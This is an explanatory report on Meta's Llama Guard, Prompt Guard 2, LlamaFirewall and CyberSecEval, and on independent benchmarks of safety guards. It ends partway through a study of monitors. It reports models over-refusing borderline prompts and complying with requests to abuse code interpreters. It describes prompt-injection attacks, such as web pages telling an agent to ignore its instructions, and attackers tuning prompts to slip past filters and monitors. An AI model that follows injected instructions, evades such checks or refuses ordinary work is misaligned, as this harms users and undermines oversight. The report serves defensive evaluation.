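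To check the detector's accuracy, Meta's researchers labelled 50 model outputs per language by hand. Of the outputs the detector flagged, 96% were insecure, but it found only 79% of all the insecure ones. Rules of this kind also miss many flaws that depend on what a program is for. For example, a function that shows a patient's records to any logged-in user may look normal line by line, because the mistake is a missing check on whose records they are. Wan and colleagues recommend further testing before the code goes into use.

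### CyberSecEval as a set of tests

CyberSecEval is a collection of test prompts and scoring programs that developers run on a model before deciding whether to use it and which protections to add. It does not block anything. Meta has extended it three times.

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2023 | Insecure code; help with cyberattacks |
| 2 | April 2024 | Prompt injection; code interpreter abuse; exploiting software flaws; false refusals |
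| 3 | July 2024 | Personalised phishing; help for human attackers; autonomous attacks |
| 4 | April 2025 | Repairing software flaws; defensive security work |

For the insecure-code test in version 1 of CyberSecEval, the researchers used their detector to find insecure lines in open-source projects. They gave a model the ten lines before each one, had it continue the code, and ran the detector on the result. Seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families produced insecure code 30% of the time on average. Models that were better at coding did so more often, perhaps because they had learned more of the insecure practices in their training data. The models also complied with 53% of requests for help with cyberattacks.

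This test can't show how well Code Shield works, because both use the same detector. Code Shield removes the code that the test would count as insecure, and flaws that the detector misses don't affect the score, so the hand-labelled sample is better evidence.

Version 2 added tests for prompt injection, the risk that Willison had found missing. In one test, the developer's instructions include a secret key that the model must not reveal, and a second text tries to get the model to reveal it. Another language model judges whether the reply contains the key. Bhatt and colleagues reported in their 2024 summary that 26% to 41% of injections succeeded, depending on the model, but their detailed results give a minimum of 17.1%.

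The researchers also tested whether models would misuse a code interpreter, such as by writing and running a program to erase the host computer's hard drive. The models complied with between 13% and 47% of these requests. On the older test, which measures whether models help with cyberattacks, average compliance had fallen from 52% to 28%. To check that models weren't refusing everything about security, the researchers added borderline prompts about legitimate security work. Several models refused fewer than 15% of these, but one version of Code Llama refused 70%.

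### What the tests found about Llama 3 405B

Meta used CyberSecEval to test Llama 3 405B, the largest model in its July 2024 release. Prompt injections succeeded 21.7% of the time. Some of these tests involved only breaking the developer's rules, such as getting a model acting as a teaching assistant to discuss other subjects, so a successful injection wouldn't always cause serious damage. But the result does mean that a developer can't rely on the model alone to protect secret information in its instructions.

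The model also complied with 10.4% of the prompts that tried to abuse a code interpreter, compared with 3.8% for the 70-billion-parameter version. In the same month, Wan and colleagues reported only 1% for the 405B model. A tenfold difference on what appears to be the same test makes it hard to rely on either number. Wan and colleagues also report that adding Llama Guard 3 reduced compliance to zero, but they expect real attackers to find ways around both the model and the filter. Their first recommendation is a secure sandbox, an isolated environment in which malicious code can do little harm.

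Llama Guard 3 cut the 405B model's violations on requests for help with cyberattacks by 50.4% when it checked both prompts and replies. But checking both led to a false refusal rate of 10% on borderline security prompts, compared with 2% when it checked only replies.

Llama 3 405B wrote insecure code in 31% of tests where it continued an existing program and 39% of tests where it followed an instruction. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was only slightly better, at 30% and 35%.

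Version 3 also tested whether the model could help people attack others. Human graders rated the persuasiveness of its phishing conversations at 2.62 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo. In another experiment, 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts, attempted hacking exercises with a search engine and then with the model as well. The model made no statistically significant difference to their performance. Working by itself, it failed to gain access to a vulnerable computer in all 23 attempts. Wan and colleagues concluded that the risks were comparable to those from other leading models of 2024, but this is little evidence about the much stronger models released since.

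Version 4 added tests of defensive ability. AutoPatchBench measures whether an AI system can repair security flaws. CyberSOCEval, which Meta developed with the security company CrowdStrike, measures whether a system can interpret system logs and threat reports. Meta also runs the Llama Defenders Program, which gives selected organisations new tools to protect their own systems. Its partners include AT&T, Bell Canada and Zendesk.

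### Prompt Guard 2 and LlamaFirewall

Meta replaced Prompt Guard in April 2025 with two classifiers, one with 86 million parameters and a faster one with 22 million. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* compares them with the original on a new private set of jailbreaks, with each threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The larger new model caught 97.5% of the attacks, the smaller one 88.7% and the original 21.2%. In 2024, the original had caught 97.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks on another test, but it also flagged 3.9% of harmless prompts. Meta attributes much of the improvement to a new training method that more reliably gives known attack patterns the highest scores.

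Meta also narrowed the new version's task by dropping the "injection" label, whose objective it found "too broad to be useful". Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. That definition covers a web page that tells the model to ignore its instructions and praise a candidate, but probably not one that politely asks for praise, even though the recruiter is misled in both cases.

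Meta addresses the polite version with AlignmentCheck, part of a larger tool called LlamaFirewall that also includes Prompt Guard 2 and Code Shield. AlignmentCheck is designed for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps and use other software to do so. A second language model follows the agent's reasoning and actions and compares them with what the user asked for. If the recruiter asked for an honest assessment and the agent starts planning to praise the candidate because of instructions on the page, LlamaFirewall can stop the agent before it finishes.

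*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignmentCheck as still experimental, although Meta uses LlamaFirewall in its own products. Chennabasappa told Help Net Security that developers can also use LlamaFirewall with other companies' models, including closed ones.

Meta tested these tools on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents carry out tasks while attackers try to redirect them. The results below come from The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) and DeepLearning.AI's research summary *Cybersecurity for Agents*.

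| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, with minimal loss of usefulness | 7.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, with a 3% loss of usefulness | 3.3% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck | 1.75% |

The two results for Prompt Guard 2 again show the effect of the threshold. At the stricter setting, it prevented 81.2% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 67.6% for the original Prompt Guard and 22.2% for the best competing classifier in Meta's comparison. AlignmentCheck prevented more, but it requires running a large language model alongside the agent. In a separate private test, AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks and raised false alarms in 2.5% of harmless cases.

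With both tools in place, the agents' utility on AgentDojo, the share of assigned tasks they complete, fell to 42.7%. The Daily Pac calls this a modest drop, so the filters can't have caused most of the failures. A deployer still has to decide whether stopping about nine in ten attacks that would otherwise succeed is worth the extra cost and the lost tasks. It probably is for an agent that can send money, but an agent that only summarises public news may need less protection.

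*Indirect Prompt Injections*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, identifies flawed measures of success and programming errors in AgentDojo and three similar benchmarks. On each of the four, a simple defence built for the paper had either no successful attacks or the lowest rate of them, so a very low rate on AgentDojo may be easier to reach than it looks. Meta also warns that attackers may design prompts specifically to get past Prompt Guard 2, and a fixed set of attacks can't measure how well a filter holds up against someone who keeps adjusting the wording until it works.

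Prompt Guard 2 is still the version Meta offers developers (*Llama Prompt Guard 2*), on a site that now also lists the newer Muse models. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions security tools check, includes LlamaFirewall among the frameworks that combine several detectors.

Meta has answered Willison's complaint about the definition and given developers ways to measure and reduce the risk. His hunch about a fix has proved more accurate than Meta's launch material. Chennabasappa and colleagues built LlamaFirewall partly because of "the absence of deterministic solutions", meaning methods that block an attack every time. A deployer who needs that certainty has to limit what the agent can do. For example, if an assistant reads web pages but cannot send email, instructions on those pages cannot make it send any.

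## What Llama Guard adds to Llama 3 in Meta's own tests

Llama Guard can't block all harmful content, so a deployer needs to know how many violations it prevents and how many harmless questions it turns away. Meta measured both on the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, and published the results in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper for its July 2024 release. When Llama Guard 3 checked both prompts and replies in English, the violation rate fell by 86%, but the false refusal rate rose by 102%. When it checked only the replies, the violation rate fell by 75% and the false refusal rate rose by 25%. A deployer who uses only the output filter therefore gets most of the protection with about a quarter of the extra false refusals.

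### The test and what its percentages mean

Meta's test has more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability, some single messages and others longer conversations. Meta measured the violation rate with adversarial prompts, which range from a plain question about hacking voting machines to elaborate jailbreaks. It measured the false refusal rate with borderline prompts, such as one asking how to steal the spotlight from a best friend. Meta counts a refusal as false if the model could plausibly have given a safe and helpful answer.

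The percentages are changes relative to the chat model alone. A 102% rise in the false refusal rate (FRR) means it slightly more than doubled, which could be from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%. Meta plots the actual rates in charts, but its tables give only the changes. Meta had trained Llama 3 on borderline prompts to keep false refusals low, and doubling a low rate adds few refusals.

For an invented example, suppose the chat model alone has a VR of 5% and an FRR of 4%. With both filters, the VR is 5% × (1 − 0.86), or 0.7%, and the FRR is 4% × (1 + 1.02), or about 8.1%. The same calculation for each arrangement gives:

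| Arrangement (invented starting rates) | VR | FRR |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 5% | 4% |
| Input filter only | 1.2% | 7.8% |
| Output filter only | 1.25% | 5% |
| Both filters | 0.7% | 8.1% |

### What the input filter adds to the output filter

Suppose testers send this invented system 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 borderline ones. The chat model alone gives 50 violating replies and 40 false refusals. The output filter prevents about 37 violations and adds 10 false refusals, so it stops nearly four violations for each harmless question it blocks. Adding the input filter prevents only five or six more violations and adds about 31 false refusals, so it blocks between five and six harmless questions for each extra violation it prevents.

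The ratio depends on the chat model and on its users. If users send *H* harmful prompts and *B* borderline ones, the number of extra false refusals for each extra violation prevented is:

$$\frac{(2.02 - 1.25) \times \text{FRR} \times B}{(0.25 - 0.14) \times \text{VR} \times H} = 7 \times \frac{\text{FRR}}{\text{VR}} \times \frac{B}{H}$$

Here FRR and VR are the chat model's own false refusal and violation rates. If FRR is 4%, VR is 5%, and there are as many borderline prompts as harmful ones, the result is 5.6 added false refusals for each harmful answer prevented. With ten borderline prompts for every harmful one, it is 56. A deployer might still accept that where a single harmful answer could do serious damage, but it's a serious drawback for a homework helper.

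The input filter adds so little because the two filters mostly catch the same violations. Of every 100 violations by the chat model, the input filter alone stops 76 and the output filter alone stops 75. Together they stop 86, so 65 must be caught by both. The other 14 get past both filters, compared with about 6 if their misses were independent (0.24 × 0.25). The same classifier serves as both filters, so it probably misses similar violations in each role. In all eight languages Meta tested, more violations got past both filters than would have if the misses were independent.

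The input filter has the larger downside because it judges a question before there is an answer. Someone who asks how to steal the spotlight from a friend may get harmless advice about telling better stories, but only the output filter evaluates that advice. Meta also found that prompts were much harder to label than replies, for both people and language models. According to the project-free-llama copy of Meta's Llama Guard 4 card, the advantage of an input filter is that it can stop unsafe content before the chat model responds.

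*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) found a similar pattern with Jev, a different guard. The study used XSTest, a public test that includes harmless prompts written to sound harmful. As an input filter, Jev blocked 24 of these, and the chat model refused only three more. The study also covers a compromise in which Jev immediately blocks prompts with high harm scores and checks the reply only when the prompt's score is mid-range.

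### Differences between languages

Meta repeated the test in the seven other languages that Llama Guard 3 supports. Each cell shows the change in VR, then the change in FRR. The languages with the largest reductions in violations come first.

| Language | Both filters | Output filter | Input filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −86%, +102% | −75%, +25% | −76%, +95% |
| German | −77%, +37% | −60%, +14% | −57%, +32% |
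| Hindi | −71%, +62% | −54%, +14% | −54%, +60% |
| Portuguese | −65%, +39% | −57%, +13% | −51%, +35% |
| Spanish | −60%, +27% | −50%, +10% | −41%, +26% |
| French | −59%, +29% | −45%, +4% | −38%, +27% |
| Thai | −51%, +39% | −39%, +8% | −43%, +37% |
| Italian | −48%, +29% | −34%, +5% | −34%, +27% |

Meta's headline figure is a 65% average reduction in violations, which matches the mean of the eight results for both filters. The output filter adds far fewer false refusals than the input filter in every language. It also prevents at least as many violations in all but English and Thai, where the input filter is ahead by one and four points.

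The filters remove a smaller share of violations in Italian than in English, but Italian users may not see more harmful replies. For example, if the chat model had a violation rate of 4% in Italian and 15% in English, adding both filters would reduce it to about 2.1% in each. The tests also differ between languages, because Meta combined prompts written by native speakers with some translated from its English set.

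The classifier's scores on its own do not predict these results well. In Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3, French has the highest F1 of the seven languages other than English, at 0.943, compared with 0.877 for German. But the two filters together removed 59% of violations in French and 77% in German. The card also shows that Llama Guard 3 raised more false alarms than Llama Guard 2 in three languages. In Spanish, for example, it flagged 2.3% of harmless messages, up from 0.1%.

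### Differences between harm categories

Meta also breaks down the English reductions in VR by category. The largest reductions with both filters come first:

| Category | Both filters | Output filter | Input filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| Sexual content | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| Intellectual property | −100% | −100% | −88% |
| Defamation | −100% | −100% | −86% |
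| Non-violent crimes | −100% | −80% | −80% |
| Hate | −91% | −82% | −36% |
| Sex-related crimes | −88% | −75% | −75% |
| Violent crimes | −80% | −53% | −67% |
| Specialised advice | −70% | −70% | −70% |
| Self-harm and suicide | −62% | −31% | −62% |
| Privacy | −60% | −60% | −40% |
| Child sexual exploitation | −59% | −47% | −53% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Meta explains in a footnote that the rates for indiscriminate weapons were too low for the test to measure. The chat model evidently gave so few violating replies about these weapons that the filters had nothing measurable to remove. The result therefore doesn't show how well or poorly Llama Guard would catch such a reply.

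Meta also warns in the footnote that the rates aren't necessarily zero. If a test had 150 prompts about weapons, for instance, a model with a true VR of 2% would still have about a 5% chance of producing no violations.

The other rows probably depend on small numbers too. The three figures for hate match 10, 9 and 4 violations out of 11, and those for self-harm match 8, 4 and 8 out of 13. Every remaining category with a measurable result fits a total of 17 or fewer. Meta doesn't give the counts, and larger ones could produce the same percentages, but so many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. If the hate category contained 11 violations, catching one more would change its result by nine percentage points.

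The largest differences may still be real. The output filter stopped far more hate than the input filter, perhaps because a request for a joke about a nationality can look innocent until the model writes the joke. The input filter did better on self-harm, and adding the output filter made no difference, possibly because the danger is clearer in the user's message than in the reply.

The perfect scores for defamation, elections and intellectual property are surprising, because judging these categories can require current facts that the classifier lacks. A classifier could reach 100% on defamation, for example, by flagging almost anything negative about a named person. The category results wouldn't show this, because Meta reports only one false refusal rate for all categories combined.

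### Switching categories on and off

Meta publishes results for each category to help developers decide which categories to use. Developers can turn off a category by removing it from the list in Llama Guard's prompt. The input and output checks use separate prompts, according to Meta's documentation, so their lists can differ.

In six categories (defamation, elections, intellectual property, privacy, sexual content and specialised advice), the output filter alone did as well as both filters together. By Meta's figures, a deployer could check these six only in the output filter without losing protection. The input filter would then no longer block harmless questions for seeming to involve, for example, medical advice. Meta didn't report testing this arrangement, and the counts are small, so a deployer should test it before using it.

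Removing a category from both filters is a harder decision. A clinic that switches off specialised advice gives up the 70% reduction in that category so that the filter no longer blocks its assistant's answers to medical questions. Meta's results don't include an FRR for each category, so the clinic can't tell from them how many false refusals it would avoid. To find out, it would have to run its own patients' questions through the system with the category on and then off.

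### Why most flagged replies may be harmless

Meta also tested Llama Guard 3 separately from the chat model, on replies already labelled safe or unsafe. In English, it flagged 93.1% of the unsafe replies (its recall) and 4.0% of the safe ones (its false positive rate). Of the replies it flagged, 94.7% were unsafe (its precision).

That precision wouldn't hold in most products. The three figures together imply that about 43% of the replies in Meta's test set were unsafe, while a typical chatbot produces far fewer. Suppose that 1% of a product's replies are harmful. Out of 10,000 replies, 100 are harmful and Llama Guard flags 93 of them. It also flags 4% of the 9,900 harmless replies, which is 396. Only about 19% of the flagged replies are harmful:

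$$\frac{0.931 \times 0.01}{0.931 \times 0.01 + 0.040 \times 0.99} \approx 0.19$$

This is a base-rate effect. When harmful replies are rare, even a small error rate on the many harmless ones produces more false flags than correct ones.

| Share of replies that are harmful | Share of flagged replies that are harmful |
|---|---|
| 43% (roughly Meta's test set) | 95% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 1% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

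In this example, the filter still lowers the harmful share of replies that reach users from 1% to about 0.07%. But a deployer who suspended an account after every flag would be wrong about four times in five.

The calculation assumes that Llama Guard's error rates are the same in the product as in Meta's test, but they may differ. The harmless replies in such a test may be harder to tell apart from harmful ones than ordinary conversation about recipes or homework, so the false positive rate could be lower in the product. If it were 0.5%, about 65% of flagged replies would be harmful.

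Recall may also be lower in practice. In Meta's test with the 405B model, the output filter removed only 75% of English violations, compared with the 93.1% that Llama Guard caught when Meta tested it alone. Meta obtained unsafe examples for training by prompting a language model to stop refusing. Replies produced that way may be easier to recognise than those that get past a chat model's safety training, which may partly explain the gap. With a recall of 75%, the share of flagged replies that are harmful falls from 19% to 16%.

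False alarms are more common when the chat model uses tools such as web search. On those replies, Llama Guard 3 flagged 88.4% of the harmful ones and 17.6% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if 1% of replies were harmful, only about 5% of flagged replies would be harmful.

Compressing the classifier makes little difference to its accuracy. Meta also released a version that stores its weights as 8-bit numbers, which makes it more than 40% smaller. In English, recall fell from 0.931 to 0.925 and the false positive rate did not change. Across the other languages, recall fell from 0.805 to 0.785, so the compressed version misses about two more of every hundred unsafe replies.

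### Comparisons with other companies' models

Meta also compared Llama 3 405B with two competing complete systems, which it accessed through their makers' online services, and a competing open model, which it ran itself. With Llama Guard, the 405B model was at least as safe as both systems in every supported language, and its FRR was competitive. Without Llama Guard, it had a much lower VR than the open model but a higher FRR.

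Meta does not name the competitors because, it says, the benchmarks are internal and outsiders can't reproduce the numbers. This also means that nobody outside the company can check whether the prompts favoured one system over another.

Meta's tests may favour its own systems. Meta drew heavily on the MLCommons hazard taxonomy for its benchmarks and trained Llama Guard 3 on the same taxonomy, partly with data it had collected for the chat model's safety training. Competitors may have followed other policies that allowed some of the replies Meta counted as violations. This matters less when comparing Llama 3 with and without Llama Guard, since the chat model, prompts and policy are the same in both cases. But Llama Guard may still do worse under another company's policy.

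The tests also cover only the 405B model. Many deployers run the 8B or 70B versions, which may make different mistakes, so the percentage reductions may not carry over.

### The missing figures for Llama 4

Meta's card for Llama Guard 4 doesn't include equivalent results for Llama 4. Meta says only that in some internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, and also raised the overall refusal rate more. In the Llama 3 results, however, the input filter prevented slightly fewer violations than the output filter on average. The overall refusal rate differs from the FRR because it also counts correct refusals.

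The card does give results for the classifier alone, which Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, also published when Llama Guard 4 came out. Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% on English replies. If 1% of all replies were harmful, only about 6% of the replies it flagged would be harmful. For Llama Guard 3, the same assumption gives about 4.5% on this test and 19% on the 2024 test, so the same classifier can look about four times as precise on one of Meta's tests as on another.

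Llama Guard 4 caught 41% of unsafe replies to prompts with one image, 10 percentage points more than the earlier image classifier. With several images, it caught 61%, 20 points more. This comparison is uneven because the earlier classifier accepts only one image, and Meta gave it only the last one. In both cases, Llama Guard 4 also flagged 9% of safe replies.

These results can't be converted into a VR or FRR for Llama 4, because both rates also depend on which prompts the chat model refuses and what it writes when it answers. NVIDIA, which offers Llama Guard 4 through its own service, tells developers to make sure the classifier meets the requirements of their industry and use case. For Llama 4, that means running their own tests on harmful and borderline prompts, with the filters on and off.

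## How Llama Guard performs in independent tests

Meta tested Llama Guard on the hazard categories it had trained the classifier to detect. Researchers outside Meta have since tested it on other organisations' rules, where it performed worse. Llama Guard 4 caught more than 90% of the openly harmful requests in two public collections, but less than 4% of examples that broke European data-protection rules. In most comparisons from 2025 and 2026, newer open-weight guards catch more harmful text than Llama Guard does, although some also flag far more harmless text.

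### Rules that Meta did not write

The broadest of these tests is *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which takes over 1,000 rules from more than 150 published policies by sources such as social media platforms, employers, financial authorities and bar associations. For each rule, a language model with little safety training wrote examples that break it, then rewrote them as harmless examples on the same topic. Under a rule against fabricated evidence, the unsafe example might ask for help forging a contract, and the safe one might ask how courts detect forgeries. The dataset has over 100,000 examples, about half of them safe.

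Kang and colleagues ran 19 guards, including five Llama Guard models, on these examples. Each cell below shows recall, then F1. Granite Guardian is IBM's open guard.

| Source of the rules | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 | Granite Guardian 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 69.8%, 0.816 | 75.9%, 0.835 | 90.0%, 0.850 |
| Law | 49.2%, 0.442 | 65.8%, 0.566 | 74.3%, 0.802 |
| Finance | 49.0%, 0.496 | 60.6%, 0.585 | 86.0%, 0.904 |
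| Social media (messaging) | 49.4%, 0.612 | 54.8%, 0.621 | 81.6%, 0.711 |
| Code generation | 7.5%, 0.138 | 29.0%, 0.390 | 54.6%, 0.638 |
| Human resources (service companies) | 17.7%, 0.274 | 23.7%, 0.363 | 89.1%, 0.801 |
| Education | 19.0%, 0.286 | 23.1%, 0.335 | 84.4%, 0.800 |
| EU AI Act | 38.7%, 0.370 | 3.8%, 0.053 | 79.3%, 0.679 |
| GDPR, the EU's data-protection law | 24.5%, 0.327 | 3.4%, 0.060 | 87.8%, 0.782 |

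Llama Guard does best on cybersecurity, which is close to the crimes in its default categories. It does badly on rules about hiring, schools and insecure code, which those categories barely cover.

The law row looks respectable until it is compared with chance. When half the examples are safe, F1 depends on recall (*R*) and the false positive rate (FPR):

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1 + R + \text{FPR}}$$

A guard that flagged 65.8% of all examples at random would have a recall and an FPR of 65.8%, and an F1 of 0.568. Llama Guard 4's F1 was 0.566. The comparison is rough, because averaging over several sets of rules can also lower F1, but it suggests that the guard barely distinguished lawful requests from unlawful ones.

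One likely cause is the category for specialised advice, which covers legal and financial matters. If the guard flags requests about legal subjects in general, it will flag both a request for help with forgery and a question about how courts detect it. Results from earlier versions support this explanation. The original Llama Guard had no such category and caught 6.4% of the law violations. Llama Guard 2 added the category and caught 86.6%, but its F1 was 0.622, slightly below the 0.634 expected from random flagging at that rate.

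Newer versions score better on average, but not in every category. On rules from Instagram, which Meta owns, average F1 across 23 categories rose from 0.294 for the first Llama Guard to 0.605 for Llama Guard 4. The hate speech score was highest for Llama Guard 3, at 0.777, and fell to 0.734 for Llama Guard 4.

Kang and colleagues also found that Llama Guard 3 1B had a higher average F1 than the 8B model, 0.485 against 0.423, and concluded that larger guard models aren't always better. But flagging by coin toss would also have scored higher than the 8B model, with an F1 of 0.5. In all twelve columns of their results, the 1B model's F1 is within about one point of that of random flagging.

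That may reflect a problem with how the test ran the small model, since it has worked well elsewhere. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the same 1B model served as an input filter for high-risk medical questions and blocked more than 98% of the harmful ones, along with 6.4% of the harmless clinical ones. But good results in one domain evidently don't carry over to another. Google's ShieldGemma 2B blocked a similar share of the harmful questions in the same test, with a false positive rate of only 1.3%, yet it caught none of the finance or law violations in Poly-Guard.

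Poly-Guard also found that most guards did better on conversations than on single statements or instructions, probably because the surrounding messages make the intent clearer. Disguised examples got past the five leading guards at average rates from 20% to 93%, though Llama Guard was not among the five.

### Comparisons with newer guards

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard in 2025. It classifies messages as safe, controversial or unsafe, and the deployer decides how to treat the controversial ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released the same year, uses reasoning to apply a policy that the deployer supplies.

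Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, compared both with Llama Guard 4 and eleven other guards on 79,331 English prompts. They work at the AI company Domyn, which made none of the guards. They published precision and recall, and the false positive rates below are calculated from those figures and the numbers of safe and unsafe prompts.

| Guard | Unsafe prompts caught | Safe prompts flagged |
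|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84% | 46% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 69% | 25% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as safe | 47% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 25% | 7% |

Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. Qwen3Guard comes first by that measure, but it flags 46% of harmless prompts, which would make it unusable in most products. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a guard adapted to a local language setting, reports that false positives in deployment can substantially degrade the user experience and raise maintenance costs.

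With "controversial" counted as safe, Qwen3Guard still catches more unsafe prompts than Llama Guard 4 on this test and flags fewer safe ones.

The 33% figure depends heavily on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text that supplied about 85% of the prompts. Google's Perspective API has scored these texts for toxicity, and Harsh and colleagues counted a text as unsafe if its highest score was above 0.5. Most of the test's labels are therefore based on another classifier's scores for hostile or crude language. Llama Guard 4 caught only 22% of the texts labeled unsafe in this collection. It caught 92% of the openly harmful requests from HarmBench and 93% of those from StrongREJECT, but the test included only 257 prompts from these two collections.

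The results by category show the same split. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the violent prompts and 82% of those about suicide and self-harm, but only 12% of the profanity. Meta's taxonomy has no category for swearing, so most of those misses are correct under the guard's own policy. Harsh and colleagues' explanation, that Llama Guard relies on keywords, seems unlikely because the guard did worst on profanity, the easiest category to detect from keywords.

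Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, ran another comparison that neither Meta nor Alibaba organised. They work at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco. They took 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of them unsafe, and collected replies from four models that write out their reasoning before answering. The 18 guards had to judge the prompts, the reasoning and the final replies. The F1 scores for both languages combined were:

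| Guard | Prompts | Reasoning | Final replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.731 | 0.631 | 0.660 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.665 | 0.507 | 0.629 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.870 | 0.796 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.884 | 0.757 | 0.836 |

Three large language models voted on the correct labels, and one of them came from the Qwen team, which could have helped Qwen3Guard a little. That wouldn't explain why gpt-oss-safeguard also scored well ahead of Llama Guard. But gpt-oss-safeguard came second to last in the Domyn test, which shows how much the results depend on the choice of prompts.

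Llama Guard 4 also scored below Llama Guard 3 on all three tasks, although Meta's own figures show an improvement. Poly-Guard's results are mixed, with Llama Guard 4 ahead in ten of twelve columns but far behind in the two on European law. Developers who handle only text have little reason to assume that the newer version is better.

Makers of rival guards have also published comparisons, and their methods deserve more suspicion. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen3Guard 8B an average F1 of 0.900 on English prompts, compared with 0.794 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.759 for Llama Guard 4. But Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label can count as either safe or unsafe, and the Qwen team used whichever scored better on each dataset. With either choice applied to every dataset, the average is about 0.86, still clearly ahead of Llama Guard 3.

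Llama Guard 4's main strength is its low rate of false alarms. *Exstill* (2026), which introduces two competing guards, reports that Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% of the harmless prompts in one test, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. One of the new guards, however, flagged only 9.8% and had an English F1 score 13 to 15 points higher than Llama Guard 4's. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's own guard, Granite Guardian, led a comparison across 40 datasets by the European Commission's research centre.

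### Performance in other languages

The Qwen team's tests cover the widest range of languages. On toxic prompts in 40 languages, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.500 in English and an average of 0.460 in the 30 less prominent languages. Because it also scores poorly in English, its weakness on this test has little to do with language. Like the Domyn test, this one focuses on toxic speech.

On model replies in 17 languages, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.697 in English and 0.658 on average. Llama Guard 4 scored slightly lower in English, at 0.664, but averaged only 0.534 and fell to 0.468 in Arabic, which Meta doesn't list among the model's supported languages. Wu and colleagues found a similar drop for Llama Guard 4 on prompts, from 0.691 in English to 0.574 in Chinese, while Llama Guard 3 scored 0.73 in both languages.

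Harmful prompts are easier to recognise in any language when they are plainly worded. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) includes a test of 100 simple harmful prompts in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Bengali and Hindi. Llama Guard 3 8B's scores imply that it caught between 90 and 98 of them in each language. The test has no harmless prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100.

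A written policy may also work differently in different languages. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes work at Mozilla.ai on guards for assistants that advise refugees and asylum seekers. The guards scored replies differently when the same policy was written in Farsi instead of English. They also often approved replies they couldn't verify, since the text of a reply doesn't show whether the charity it recommends exists.

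### Why the rankings disagree

In two tests on models' written reasoning, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard ranked in opposite order. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard 8B led by 25 points. In *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), which used a different set of reasoning texts, Llama Guard 4 led by 24 points, with an average F1 of 0.745 against 0.504.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each dataset counts as unsafe. The Qwen team compared results on Aegis, which has strict labels, and OpenAI's moderation set, which is more permissive. With Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label counted as unsafe, the 8B model scored 0.914 on Aegis and 0.688 on OpenAI's set. With it counted as safe, the scores were 0.760 and 0.813. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.795 on OpenAI's set, about 11 points above Qwen3Guard's first score there and two points below its second.

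Counting that label as unsafe has the same effect as lowering the threshold for flagging a message. A fair comparison therefore has to hold something constant, such as the share of harmless messages each guard flags. Most of these studies instead use each guard's default setting, which favors cautious guards when the tester values recall and permissive ones when the tester values precision.

The labels are also open to dispute. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes relabeling samples from nine safety datasets under one taxonomy. Three language models agreed on both the verdict and the category for 20,133 samples, and people settled the other 12,327, or 38%. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of AI annotators gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of the samples in BeaverTails, a dataset that both Domyn and the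 Qwen team used. A lead of two or three points on a dataset with this much disagreement means very little.

*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) also used Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and a third guard to label requests and replies, and the guards often disagreed on the same item. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), written by the makers of another guard, reviewed 1,420 apparent errors and attributed many of them to the datasets. The makers had an interest in that conclusion, but the relabelling work makes it plausible.

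Disagreement is greater for prompts than for replies. According to the Qwen team, this is because some datasets label a borderline question safe, on the assumption that the chat model will answer it safely, while others treat the question itself as the risk. Scores on prompts alone therefore depend more on how the tester judges borderline questions. The Domyn comparison tested only prompts.

### Whether the guard and the chat model miss the same requests

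Even an accurate recall figure can overstate how much a guard improves safety, because it may include requests that the chat model would have refused anyway.

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) gave 647 harmful requests, each in three wordings, to Gemma 4 31B, a Google chat model, and recorded which ones it answered. Karne then ran the guards on the same requests, with each guard's threshold set so that it flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. In the version of the test where Gemma answered most often, it answered 340 requests and refused 307.

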